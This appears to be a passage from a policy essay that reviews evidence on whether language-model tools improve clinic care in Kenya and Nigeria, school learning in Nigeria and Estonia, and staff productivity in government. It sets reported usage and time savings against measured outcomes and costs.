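*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, suggests caution about judging care from notes. The Gates Foundation and the World Bank funded the work. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after reading a language model's advice. A doctor then independently examined and treated each patient, and later compared the worker's two plans without knowing which was the revised one.

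In 95 per cent of visits, the health workers reported that the model helped them provide better care, and they changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients. But the doctors found an error in 64 per cent of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The revised plans left out slightly fewer medicines but included more tests of little use. The workers added 27 tests for anaemia, one of which was positive.

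Academic physicians who read the notes of 59 selected patients, without meeting them, thought the revised plans were clearly better. Much of their disagreement with the treating doctors concerned patients with high blood pressure. Abaluck and colleagues could not tell whether the academics better understood the long-term risks or the treating doctors knew that a patient had more urgent problems.

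The same problem affects the Penda results. A tool that prompts clinicians to complete their notes will make the notes look better even if the patient gets the same care. The error reductions Korom and colleagues reported are therefore weaker evidence of public benefit than a fall in treatment failures would have been.

The Kano study also has limits. The health workers knew that someone else would treat the patients, and they would normally have referred 77 per cent of them to a doctor. The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon.

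### Tutoring with a teacher in the room

The most encouraging result comes from *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank study of an after-school English programme in Edo State, Nigeria. Vota (2025) reports that in mid-2024 teachers led 800 students in their first year of senior secondary school through exercises with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Copilot was free, so the programme did not depend on a special agreement with Microsoft.

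*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* reports that the programme raised English scores by 0.23 standard deviations after six weeks, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The gain was 0.31 standard deviations on a test that also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI.

The World Bank's *People-centered AI in education* equates the larger figure with one and a half to two years of typical schooling. By the same conversion, the English gain is worth 1.1 to 1.5 years, which is still large for six weeks. But the students got extra lessons and a teacher's attention as well as Copilot, so the trial shows that the whole programme worked without showing how much the model added.

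AI also seems to help less experienced teachers most. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026) cites evidence that student pass rates rose by nine percentage points when inexperienced tutors used AI support, with smaller gains for experienced tutors.

Pupils who use chatbots without such support may not benefit. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean review of an OpenAI report on education, cites international test data in which pupils who used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science. This does not prove that chatbots lowered the scores, since struggling pupils may use them more.

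| Study | Model and support | Sample | Measured result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penda, first study | GPT-4o; joint work by Penda and OpenAI | 39,849 visits | Fewer errors in reviewed notes; no clear change in how patients felt | OpenAI staff among the authors; errors judged from notes |
| Penda, randomised trial | GPT-4o; Gates Foundation, with OpenAI credits for the tool | 9,691 patients | Better notes; no significant fall in treatment failure | Too small to detect a modest benefit |
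| Kano clinics | A language model; Gates Foundation and World Bank | 660 patients | Little or no improvement according to treating doctors | Health workers did not treat the patients |
| Edo schools | Free Copilot, using GPT-4; World Bank study | 800 students | English scores up by 0.23 standard deviations | Extra teaching came with the model |

### Time savings that staff report

Governments have mostly evaluated AI by asking their staff how much time it saves. In late 2024 Britain's Government Digital Service gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. If they were right, the time saved was equivalent to the work of about 1,170 full-time staff. But people are poor at estimating how long a task would have taken without a tool, and saving time on emails doesn't necessarily lead to faster decisions for the public.

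The Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at 1,000 Copilot licences over the same months. It found no robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive. In observed tasks, Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it, but they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately.

Pennsylvania's state government tried ChatGPT Enterprise with 175 employees. They reported saving 95 minutes a day on the days they used it, so the figure is not comparable with the British average.

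Teachers' estimates of the time saved also vary widely. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* reports savings of around five hours a week among Slovak university educators, whereas teachers in Estonia's national programme estimated 1.8 hours. The OECD also cites a 31 per cent cut in the time that secondary science teachers in England spent on planning. Lighter workloads benefit teachers, but they do not show whether pupils learn more.

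In the Kano study, the treating doctors did not share the health workers' enthusiasm, which is the best reason to keep users' opinions separate from measured outcomes.

### Programmes that supply a whole system

Estonia's AI Leap is a national public-private partnership that brings AI into upper secondary schools. From August 2025 it gave every upper secondary teacher free access to premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and organised groups where teachers could compare methods. Teachers got access well before their pupils. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that 59 per cent of teachers had activated their accounts by December 2025 and 71 per cent by March 2026.

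Estonian teachers use AI far more than they did in late 2024. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, cites a survey from that time in which 47 per cent of teachers had never used AI for work. In the programme's own survey in spring 2026, 95 per cent of nearly 800 teachers had used it. The teachers who answered were probably keener on AI than average, since more than a quarter of all teachers had not activated their free accounts by March.

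The pupils' learning app has been less popular. It averaged 3.07 out of 5 among 182 respondents, according to Park, and more of them would advise others against it than would recommend it. Schools also differ greatly in their capacity to take part. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) describes 33 interviews with pupils and teachers at five schools. At some of these schools, people did not know how to create an account or change a password.

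AI Leap has published an independent risk assessment by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, and its first-year report includes unflattering results, but neither document measures whether pupils learned more. OpenAI usually publicises figures for activated accounts, usage and satisfaction, but it acknowledged in its November 2026 report on education that these are not evidence of learning. It sensibly recommended independent evaluations that a supplier cannot veto.

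OpenAI reports that 44,000 active educators in Kazakhstan sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month. That is about 34 each, or roughly one a day. These figures show that teachers tried ChatGPT but not whether it helped them, because a teacher might send the same number of prompts to plan an excellent lesson or to correct the model's mistakes.

In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon 1000, a $50 million programme to bring AI to 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa by 2028, starting in Rwanda. Its headline target is the number of clinics reached, which does not measure whether patients' health improves. The Penda trial is a useful guide to what the programme might achieve, but many of the clinics will lack Penda's years of experience with electronic records.

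| Programme | Main published figures | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Leap, Estonia | 71% of teachers' accounts activated; 1.8 hours a week saved; app rated 3.07 out of 5 | Usage and opinion, with a separate risk assessment |
| ChatGPT Edu, Kazakhstan | 84,000 educators trained; 1.5 million prompts in a month | Training and usage |
| OpenAI's work with Slovakia | About five hours a week saved | Educators' own estimates |
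| OneGov, United States | About 3.5 million people with access | Access |
| Horizon 1000, Africa | 1,000 clinics by 2028 | A target for access |

### What else the money could buy

The model itself cost only about four cents per patient in the Penda trial. Penda handles more than 1,000 visits a day, so checking every one would cost roughly $15,000 a year, and free access from a developer would save it only that much. By comparison, Penda and its software supplier charge outsiders up to $500 a month just to host a demonstration copy of the system, which would cover the model's cost for 12,500 patients.

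AI Consult might pay for itself. Patients in the AI group spent an average of 15 cents less on antibiotics, nearly four times the cost of the model. But Agweyu and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, and it leaves out the cost of building the software, training staff and maintaining records.

Simpler technology can also bring large improvements. Before it used language models, Penda added fixed reminders for common conditions to its record system. Within a year, adherence to treatment guidelines had risen from the national baseline of 40 per cent to over 90 per cent, though other efforts to improve quality at the same time also contributed to this rise.

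Clinics could hire people instead of using AI. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial by Okeke (2023), which found that adding one doctor to a public clinic in Nigeria significantly improved care and patients' health. This is stronger evidence than any of these AI studies offers, although a doctor costs far more than API access.

The choice is still difficult because the Penda trial is compatible both with AI preventing five treatment failures per 1,000 patients and with it preventing none. Suppose a doctor costs $10,000 a year, and the same money would buy model checks for 250,000 visits. At the higher rate, the checks would prevent 1,250 failures at $8 each, excluding other costs. If the true effect is zero, the spending would improve only the clinic's notes.

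The evidence for training is less rigorous. In a survey of 5,000 European pupils, cited by Park, 36 per cent of those without guidance from a teacher had AI do their assignments, compared with 18 per cent of those with guidance. Schools that offer guidance may differ in other ways, so training might not halve that rate elsewhere. Estonia's experience suggests that some schools need help with basic administration before they need a better model.

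*Estonia expands AI in schools with ChatGPT Edu rollout* reports that Estonia set AI Leap's initial budget at €3.2 million. That is about €139 for each of the 20,000 pupils and 3,000 teachers in the original plan. This total doesn't show whether the accounts or the training did more good.

Dennis and colleagues consider basic digital infrastructure a promising and low-risk place to start sharing the benefits of AI. Unlike usage credits, an internet connection and a good record system remain useful if a clinic changes supplier or gives up on AI. None of the trials here compared spending on access with spending on connectivity, data or training. Still, a clinic without electronic records should probably pay for those first. A clinic that already has them can try a model cheaply and spend most of its money on fitting it into daily work.

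### Whether the newest model does more good

None of these trials compared a frontier model with a cheaper one. The Penda and Edo studies used GPT-4o and GPT-4, which cheap models can now match on many tasks, so their results better indicate what a cheap model can do in 2026 than what Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra can do. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and describe their results as a benchmark for one moment in time.

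A stronger model could help where the advice itself is poor. In Kano, 53 per cent of the model's suggested changes would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's, but 35 per cent would have taken it further away. The workers were only slightly better than chance at picking the good ones. Abaluck and colleagues also gave the model the doctor's own description of each patient. This improved its advice on laboratory tests, but most of the gap remained, so better data alone would not have been enough.

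The advice at Penda was mostly good, and the larger problem was getting clinicians to act on it. Expert reviewers judged 92 per cent of 1,000 red warnings to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of these cases and not at all in 23 per cent. A more capable model would do little for a patient whose clinician dismisses the warning, and a slower model might make matters worse.

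Security work is the clearest exception, as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox with Mythos Preview suggest. The repairs were not part of a controlled trial, but they are a concrete result. A model's capability probably matters more when an expert team can check its output and act on it immediately.

A trial would have to be very large to settle the question for clinics. For example, a cheap model might cut treatment failures from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, and a frontier model might cut them to 1.25 per cent. With the Penda trial's assumptions about statistical power and clustering, researchers would need about 32,000 patients to show that the cheap model is better than no model, and about 100,000 to show that the frontier model is better than the cheap one, because halving the difference between two groups roughly quadruples the number of patients required.

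Researchers will soon be able to run a quicker but weaker test. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release anonymised records from 2,000 Penda visits by mid-2027, including the model's advice and the patients' outcomes. Anyone could then run a frontier model and a cheap one on the same records and ask doctors to compare the advice without knowing which model gave it. If the doctors saw no difference, a health ministry would have good reason to buy the cheap model. If they preferred the frontier model, the ministry would still need to test it with patients. The Kano study found that doctors who only read the notes can prefer care plans that the treating doctors consider no better.
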